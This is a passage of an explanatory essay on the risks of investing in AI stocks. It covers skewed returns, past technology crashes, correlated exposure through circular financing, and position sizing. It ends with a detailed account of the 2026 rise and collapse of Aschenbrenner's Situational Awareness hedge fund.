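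*Which U.S. Stocks Generated the Highest Long-Term Returns?* (2024) covers 29,078 stocks through 2023. They returned more than 20,000% on average over their lifetimes, but 51.6% of them lost money. Among stocks with at least twenty years of data, Nvidia had the highest annualized return, at 33%. An investor who looks only at Nvidia will therefore greatly overestimate what picking technology stocks usually achieves.

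Returns can become this uneven even if no company is better than another. For example, many identical firms might have shares that each rise 60% or fall 40% every year, with equal chances. The average return is 10% a year, so after twenty years the average share is worth 6.7 times its starting price. But a share with ten good years and ten bad ones has lost a third of its value, and only 13% of the firms do at least as well as the average. An investor who picks five firms at random has about a 49% chance of owning none of that 13%.

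Besides reasons for optimism about AI, an investor who prefers a few firms to a broad fund needs a reason to think she can identify the winners. Without one, she accepts more variance for the same expected return, so her position should be smaller under the Kelly rule.

### Losses in earlier technology booms

The IMF's *Resilience in a world of uncertainty*, an October 2025 speech, describes how markets overestimated new technologies from the railways to the internet and then corrected. Railways and the internet both succeeded as technologies. Britain's railway mileage roughly tripled between 1843 and 1850, yet the economic historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner found that railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between summer 1845 and spring 1850.

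| | Peak | Fall from peak | Back at its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railway shares | August 1845 | About 67% by April 1850 | Later than April 1850 |
| Nasdaq Composite index | March 2000 | 78% by October 2002 | April 2015 |
| Amazon | December 1999 | 94% by September 2001 | October 2009 |
| Cisco | March 2000 | 89% by October 2002 | December 2025 |

These figures leave out dividends, which would shorten the recoveries, and inflation, which would lengthen them. They also leave out the internet companies that went bankrupt. After a fall of 78%, a price has to rise by more than 350% to recover.

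Amazon and Cisco both did what optimists in 1999 hoped they would. Amazon became one of the largest companies in the world, and Cisco still sells the equipment that carries internet traffic. But a shareholder who bought at the dot-com peak waited ten years to break even on Amazon and almost twenty-six on Cisco.

The two booms are more useful for setting an upper limit on a position than for predicting how far AI shares will fall, because two cases are too few and other new technologies spread without a crash on this scale. If an investor could not bear to lose more than 15% of her wealth in an 80% fall in AI shares, she should put at most 0.15/0.80, or about 19%, of her wealth into them. This limit does not depend on her estimate of her edge, which is the least reliable number in the Kelly and Merton rules.

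### Why several AI holdings can fall together

Spreading money over several AI companies reduces risk only to the extent that they have bad years at different times. If n shares have the same volatility and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of an equal mixture is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ten shares each have a volatility of 50% and an edge of 15%, the Kelly position in an equal mix of them is 109% of wealth at a correlation of 0.5, compared with 60% in a single share. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 66%, so owning ten companies is hardly safer than owning one.

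One reason to expect high correlations in a crisis is that AI companies finance one another. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in committed future revenue. Large cloud companies (hyperscalers) made most of the equity investments, backing financially weaker AI firms that promised to buy computing capacity or chips. The equity, debt and revenue figures measure different kinds of exposure, so adding them together would be misleading.

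An investor who owns shares in an AI lab, its cloud provider and the chipmaker that supplies the cloud provider can have three holdings that depend on the same customers. Suppose the cloud provider invests $10 billion in the lab and guarantees $20 billion of its debt, and the lab agrees to buy $50 billion of computing. If the lab runs out of money, the cloud provider loses its investment, may have to repay the debt and has to find other customers for its data centres. It then orders fewer chips.

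The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", because the investments and the revenue attached to them lose value at the same time. Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* reports that about $320 billion of the debt was linked to the firms that received the investments, including debt that the investors had guaranteed. A handful of recipients accounted for much of the financing and the promised revenue. Outsiders may struggle to tell how exposed each company is. In June, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that companies often disclose the terms of such deals poorly and might pledge the same asset several times, according to Quartz (2026).

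Borrowing by shareholders is a second link, because a fund that has to meet a margin call on one AI share may sell another that has had no bad news. Financial Express reports that hedge funds' gross share positions and margin loans have grown from 10% to about 15% of advanced economies' GDP since 2024, though only part of that is in AI. Over the same period, the proportion of single stocks in leveraged exchange-traded funds rose from 16% to 28%. Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish report, attributes this to small investors who wanted leveraged exposure to AI.

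Funds that promise a multiple of a share's daily return have to sell when the share falls. A fund that promises twice the daily return might have $100 of capital and $200 of exposure. If the share falls 10%, the fund has $80 of capital and $180 of exposure, so it must cut its exposure by $20, to $160, before the next day. After a rise, it must buy. The more money such funds manage, the more they add to price moves in both directions.

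Vamvakidis and Wu note that higher government bond yields could depress the value of AI-related assets along with others. Bonds may therefore give less protection than investors expect. The IMF wrote in April 2026 that frequent supply shocks had weakened the tendency of bond prices to rise when shares fall.

The IMF has become much more pessimistic about the AI boom within a year. In October 2025 its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought a crash would hurt mainly shareholders because companies were not financing the boom with debt, according to BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*. By April 2026 the IMF had noticed the circular deals but considered their effect on financial stability modest. That October it listed an AI-driven correction among the three main risks to markets. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking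 yields as looming global market risks* reports that hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds worldwide had risen from under 1% in 2024 to 10%.

The IMF does not predict a crisis, and most of the investing companies are financially strong. In one IMF scenario, a reversal of AI investment lowers world GDP by at most 0.4% by 2028. Anthropic's shares rose during the sell-off of 4 December 2026, so AI shares do not always move together. But correlations between these shares measured in ordinary months can badly understate the risk, because the guarantees and promised purchases matter most when a large recipient cannot pay.

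### Exposure an investor already has

The Kelly and Merton rules give a total exposure, so an investor has to subtract the AI exposure she already has before she buys more. The most common source is an S&P 500 index fund, which is a large position in AI. The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025) reports that seven companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, made up 33% of the S&P 500 in October 2025. Bond funds now lend to the hyperscalers in this group too, but their losses should be much smaller unless a borrower defaults.

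People who work in AI have much more at stake. Suppose an engineer at a cloud company in San Francisco owns the assets below and has a $700,000 mortgage, for a net worth of $900,000. The losses are assumed figures for an AI slump worse than the one in autumn 2026.

| | Value | What happens in the slump | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | $200,000 | Falls 20% | $40,000 |
| Employer shares | $150,000 | Fall 60% | $90,000 |
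| House | $1,200,000 | Falls 15% | $180,000 |
| Cash | $50,000 | Keeps its value | None |
| Salary | $200,000 a year | Six months without work | $100,000 |

She would lose $410,000, or 46% of her wealth, without having deliberately bet on AI. The house causes the largest loss because she has a mortgage on it, so a 15% fall in its price takes 36% of her equity in it. If she cannot find another job, she might also have to sell the house or her employer shares when prices are lowest.

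Her first step is probably to sell her employer shares as soon as she is allowed to and put the money somewhere that does not depend on AI. If she is optimistic about the technology, she already has a bet on it through her job and her house. An employee who keeps all her shares should ask whether she would buy that many today if her employer had paid her the same amount in cash.

Merton's rule can support investing a larger share of savings when someone's pay has little to do with AI. A young nurse with $100,000 in savings may have future wages worth $900,000 today, for a total wealth of $1 million. If those wages are nearly as safe as a bond, a position of 7% of her total wealth is $70,000, or most of her savings. But she cannot spend future wages in an emergency, so she also needs enough cash to avoid selling after prices fall.

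Even a worker far from the industry has some indirect exposure. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) put the value of US shares at 226% of a year's output in January, compared with 132% in 2001. A 20% fall from that level would cost shareholders about 45% of a year's output, compared with 26% for the same fall in 2001. If shareholders then spent less, restaurants and builders would lose customers, and some staff could lose their jobs while their pension funds were shrinking.

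## The Situational Awareness fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, is the best-known attempt to profit from expecting more of AI than market prices imply. It turned $100 into more than $500 in the first half of 2026, then lost two thirds of that in July.

### From an essay to a fund

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023, in his early twenties. The company fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, an account he disputes. That June he published an essay, also called *Situational Awareness*, in which he predicted AGI by 2027. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel released the same day, he described AI as an industrial process in which each new model needs a bigger cluster of chips, the clusters need new power plants, and the industry will soon need new chip factories. If he was right, the suppliers would sell far more than other investors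 expected, whichever lab built the best model.

Aschenbrenner's first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The fund first took investors' money on 1 November 2024, according to *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a study of the fund's filings. The Business Times' *Rise and fall of Situational Awareness* notes that Aschenbrenner had no professional investing experience. He bought shares in memory makers, data-centre operators and power companies, and a private stake in Anthropic.

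He also sold software companies short, because he expected AI to replace much of what they sell. AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026) observes that both bets were on AI succeeding. Short positions can protect a fund when the whole market falls, but if investors lose faith in AI, they may sell chip shares and buy back software shares, and the fund then loses on both bets.

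### What the filings could not show

Outsiders followed the fund through Form 13F, the quarterly report that Brunnermeier and Nagel used to study hedge funds in the dot-com boom. The filing for 31 March 2026 listed $13.68 billion across 42 positions, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness unwinds hedge fund with up to $24B*. Put options made up $8.46 billion of this, including $2.04 billion on a fund of chip shares and $1.57 billion on Nvidia. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Q1 2026 13F* (2026) called the puts an $8.5 billion bet against AI chips.

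As with Michael Burry's puts, these figures are the value of the shares covered, and the form doesn't include strike prices or expiry dates. It also leaves out short positions, private companies and most shares listed abroad. The filing would therefore be the same whether the fund's puts on American chip shares were a bet on an industry-wide crash or a way to limit its losses in one if it also owned, for example, several billion dollars of SK Hynix, a memory maker listed in Seoul.

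Aschenbrenner later described the puts he held in July as crash protection, which makes it more likely that he was hedging in March too, but does not prove it. The fund's position in Micron, an American memory maker, is also unclear. Asianet Newsable's *AMD, BE, CRWV In Focus* (2026) lists a $5.6 billion Micron position as the second largest in the filing for 30 June, but by Aschenbrenner's account the fund was short Micron in July. The position may have consisted of puts, or the fund may have had a larger short position that the form did not cover.

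### What happened to $100

The table follows $100 invested at the start of 2026, after fees.

| End of | Reported return | Value |
|---|---|---|
| May | Up 270% for the year | $370 |
| June | Up 439% for the year | $539 |
| July | Down 67% for the month | $178 |
| September | Down 65% for the quarter, up 88.5% for the year | $189 |

The fund gained about 46% in June, but $100 invested at the end of that month was worth $35 three months later. Even an investor who had held the fund since January would have done better in an ordinary fund of chip shares, which more than doubled over the same nine months without borrowing.

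Reports conflict on how large the fund was before it collapsed. Hindustan Times gives $20–24 billion, while The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* cites CNBC for a peak of $45 billion. The most detailed account of Aschenbrenner's November letter to investors is a hostile one, Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026). It reports that the fund began the year with just over $4 billion and grew almost tenfold in six months, and that about 90% of that growth came from profits.

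That implies a peak of about $40 billion, including roughly $3.6 billion of new money. If the new money arrived early in the year, a 439% return on $7.6 billion gives $41 billion, so the higher figures fit the fund's returns. The lower figure may describe the fund in late July, after it had lost much of its value. It could also come from the 13F for 30 June, which listed $20.24 billion but left out foreign and private holdings. The reports of about $10 billion remaining after the collapse are harder to explain, since a 67% loss from a peak of $40–45 billion would leave $13–15 billion.

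### July 2026, step by step

At the start of July, for every $100 of its investors' money, the fund owned about $160 of assets and was short another $100. Then AI shares fell sharply. Aschenbrenner saw no fundamental cause, but Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that traders had become worried about heavy AI spending without clear returns.

The short positions added to the fund's losses. The fund made money on its short position in Micron, which fell about 30%, but it owned SK Hynix and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia, which fell 55–65%. If Hynix falls 60% and Micron falls 30%, an investor who owns $100 of Hynix and is short $100 of Micron loses $60 on Hynix and makes only $30 on Micron. The fund's puts were mostly on the shares that fell least, and several software and outsourcing companies that it had shorted rose 30–50%.

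By 22 July the fund was down 31% for the month, before fees. Two days later Aschenbrenner wrote to investors about the 439% gain and invited them to add money on 1 August. Rivals had worked out what he owned and were shorting it, expecting him to have to sell. His banks demanded more collateral, he sold shares to provide it, and the sales pushed prices down further. Sen and Saini (2026) report that he compared this to a bank run.

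Aschenbrenner tried to sell $3.5 billion of his Anthropic stake to private investors, but the deal fell through. On 29 July he began talks with Citadel, one of the largest trading firms. Before the market opened the next day, Citadel had bought a block of shares, worth about $16 billion according to Mint, at more than 10% below the market price. Financial Express' *Very expensive scars* reports that he used the proceeds to repay his lenders and close every short position. According to Freedom Bunker, he kept the Anthropic stake and about half of his listed shares, though some outlets reported that he had sold everything.

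AI shares rallied after the sale. By 21 August, Citadel had shed more than 80% of the risk it had taken on, through nearly 100 large trades, according to Asianet Newsable's *SNDK, MU, BE, NBIS Stocks Slip*.

Reports also disagree about the fund's leverage. Roytburg reports that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of capital, far more than the letter's figures suggest. Part of the difference may come from adding the fund's shorts to the assets it owned and measuring the total later in the month. If the assets had fallen 15% and the shorts had risen 7%, the fund would have lost $31 of every $100 of capital, about what it had lost by 22 July. It would then have had $243 of positions on $69 of capital, a ratio of 3.5, even with no new borrowing.

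### Thesis, timing, selection and leverage

The fund's main prediction about the technology was largely right. Companies built data centres on an enormous scale, and memory became scarce and expensive. A forum post, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), grades eight major predictions from the essay. It rates three as on track in mid-2026, four as undecided or too early to judge, and the prediction that open-source models would fade as clearly wrong.

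The fund bought SK Hynix at about 180,000 won a share, and the price later rose to 2.9 million. By November it had fallen by almost two thirds, but it was still more than five times what the fund had paid. Anyone who bought at the fund's price without borrowing still had a large gain.

To separate the other causes, suppose the assets the fund owned fell 40% in July, roughly as much as many of its known holdings did. The table shows what would be left of $100 of capital.

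| Portfolio | Left at the end of July |
|---|---|
| $100 of assets, no borrowing or shorts | $60 |
| $160 of assets, no shorts | $36 |
| $160 of assets and $100 of shorts that fall 20% | $56 |
| $160 of assets and $100 of shorts that rise 5% | $31 |

The last row is close to the fund's actual result. In this example, holding $160 of assets instead of $100 costs $24. The choice of shorts costs another $25, because the fund loses $5 on them instead of making $20. The discount on the sale to Citadel cost at least $1.6 billion, or about 4% of a $40 billion fund.

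Because the fund had borrowed, it also could not choose when to sell. Chip shares as a group passed their earlier highs within ten weeks of the sale, then crashed again that autumn.

The Free Press' *How to Lose 35 Billion* quotes a critic who advised Aschenbrenner never to "go full Kelly". His fund may have bet even more than the Kelly rule recommends. If AI shares have a volatility of 80% a year, the rule recommends holding 1.6 times one's capital in them only if they are expected to beat cash by more than 100% a year. The fund's short positions might have justified a somewhat larger holding if they had worked as hedges, but they did not.

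### What changed after the collapse

In his letter of 24 November, Aschenbrenner takes responsibility for the way he built the fund. He thinks that with a sounder structure, the fund would still have lost 50% or more in July but would not have been in danger. By his account, that structure would have reduced investors' loss by at most 17 percentage points.

The fund has stopped borrowing, suspended short selling and is looking for a chief risk officer, according to Dina's *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* (2026). Aschenbrenner expects to short shares again one day and may borrow again, but less than before. A week before the news of the letter, the Financial Times reported that he was already discussing new credit with two brokers, according to Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026).

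In September he returned to AI shares by spending about $315 million on call options that would pay only if prices rose a long way by January. Cabot Wealth's *Situational Awareness Adds Leverage the Right Way* attributes a similar trade to the fund, in calls on the data-centre company CoreWeave. The calls cost $8.40 and had a strike price of $145 when the share was at $89. Held to expiry in March, they would make a profit only if the share rose more than 72%.

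The 13F for 30 September listed $1.58 billion of positions, about two thirds of them call options. Mint takes the $315 million to be the value of those options, but the 13F counts them at the value of the shares they cover, about $1.05 billion. AI shares crashed again in October, and Freedom Bunker concluded that the fund had blown up a second time. But if the fund still had about $10 billion, losing the whole $315 million would have cost it about 3%, and no lender could have forced it to sell.

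The fund could still lose heavily on the shares it owned. The filing included $441 million of SharonAI, an Australian computing company whose shares fell 58% in October, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026). If the fund kept all those shares, it would have lost about $255 million. Bloomberg points out that the 88.5% gain runs only to the end of September. It therefore excludes both the drop in SharonAI's shares and any gain from Anthropic's flotation in November.

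### A trillion dollars by the end of 2027

The letter is mostly about the future. Aschenbrenner expects Anthropic's Claude models to do 95% of the company's research work by November 2027, and superintelligence to follow in 2028. He also expects Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annual revenue run-rate to pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Namrata Sen's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* makes clear that this figure is a run-rate, although Mint describes it as revenue for the year. If the combined run-rate grew steadily from about $130 billion in autumn 2026 to $1 trillion at the end of 2027, the two companies would take in only about $470 billion during 2027.

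For Anthropic alone, IBTimes UK reports a run-rate of $1.2 trillion in his less constrained scenario and $420 billion in a more constrained one. The $780 billion forecast reported elsewhere lies between the two. He estimates that professional investors expect $120–200 billion. The table shows how fast Anthropic would have to grow each month from its October run-rate of $81 billion.

| Run-rate at the end of 2027 | Whose forecast | Monthly growth needed |
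|---|---|---|
| $120bn | Professional investors, low | 2.8% |
| $200bn | Professional investors, high | 6.7% |
| $420bn | Aschenbrenner, heavy restrictions on AI | 12.5% |
| $780bn | Aschenbrenner, intermediate figure | 17.6% |
| $1,200bn | Aschenbrenner, fewer restrictions | 21.2% |

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 35% a month in the second quarter of 2026 and 14% a month in the third. His lowest forecast therefore requires growth to continue at almost the third-quarter rate, which he considers unusually weak, and his highest requires it to speed up again. Both are possible, but companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger, and Anthropic would have to find enough computing power as well as customers.

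Aschenbrenner suggests two ways for the labs to reach $1 trillion. They could take about 3% of the world's $30 trillion in white-collar wages, or they could find 50,000 people who each use $20 million of AI a year. He estimates that a typical Anthropic researcher already uses that much. Freedom Bunker points out that this usage is a cost to Anthropic and brings in no revenue.

His own firm is a more useful example because it pays for what it uses. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* reports that its 28 employees spend about $20 million a year on AI, roughly $700,000 each. At that rate the labs would need 1.4 million such customers instead of 50,000. By the article's calculation, if every employee of the three big multi-manager hedge funds spent three times as much as each of Aschenbrenner's, the labs would earn about $25 billion. That is only a fortieth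 of the revenue he needs.

Other critics doubt that the labs could keep the profits. Adam Majmudar, an engineer at OpenAI, thinks Aschenbrenner misunderstands what lets companies charge high prices. The investor Gavin Baker warns that everything depends on the leading labs staying ahead. The essay's mistake about open-source models supports both critics, since Aschenbrenner underestimated the labs' competitors there. Sophy Yan, another investor, doubts that AI can rebuild industrial supply chains as easily as he expects.

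His forecast for Nvidia is harder to test. He thinks the company will sell more chips over the next few years than analysts predict, but that AI will then become good enough at designing chips and writing software to destroy its advantage over competitors. Strong sales in 2027 would therefore fit both his view and that of an investor who expects Nvidia to prosper for decades. He also expects more than 400 companies in the S&P 500 to lose most of their value, but he gives no date precise enough to check soon.

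The revenue forecast is for 31 December 2027, and Anthropic's results for the last quarter of that year should largely settle whether the Anthropic part was right. Investors can check progress at the end of June 2027, when Anthropic's run-rate would be about $207 billion on a steady path to $420 billion, or about $378 billion on a steady path to $1.2 trillion. If it were below $150 billion at that point, even his restricted scenario would require a sharp acceleration.

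IBTimes UK reports that Elon Musk agrees with much of what Aschenbrenner predicts about AI but warns that the exact timing of investments matters immensely. The events of July support his warning.

### What one fund can show about market efficiency

Neither the fund's 439% gain nor its collapse proves whether the market had underpriced AI. The fund's holdings rose and fell together, so its record resembles the result of one large bet more than that of many separate ones. People also write about this fund because its gains were so extreme, while most investors who had equally confident theories about technology in 2024 and were wrong never became famous.

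When shares are this volatile, even a long record would be weak evidence of an edge. A portfolio with 50% annual volatility and a true edge of 15% a year would need about 44 years of returns for its average edge to reach twice its standard error, and the fund has existed for two years.

Aschenbrenner may also have known things that other investors did not. He worked at OpenAI, and his fund arranged the first meeting between Anthropic and SK Hynix, according to Hindustan Times. His wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, though he writes that they never discuss confidential company information. Such contacts can be legal and still give an investor a better view of future demand for memory. If they explain his early profits, those profits are evidence against the strong form of market efficiency, but only weak evidence about whether prices reflected public information.

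The collapse is better evidence about how prices move when a large investor has to sell. Citadel received a discount of more than 10% on publicly traded shares, and the market rallied once the selling stopped. This fits Shleifer and Vishny's model, with banks in the place of impatient clients. But part of the discount fairly compensated Citadel for taking on about $16 billion of volatile shares overnight, and the rally does not show what those shares were worth. Millennium and Jane Street also looked at the portfolio and decided not to buy it.
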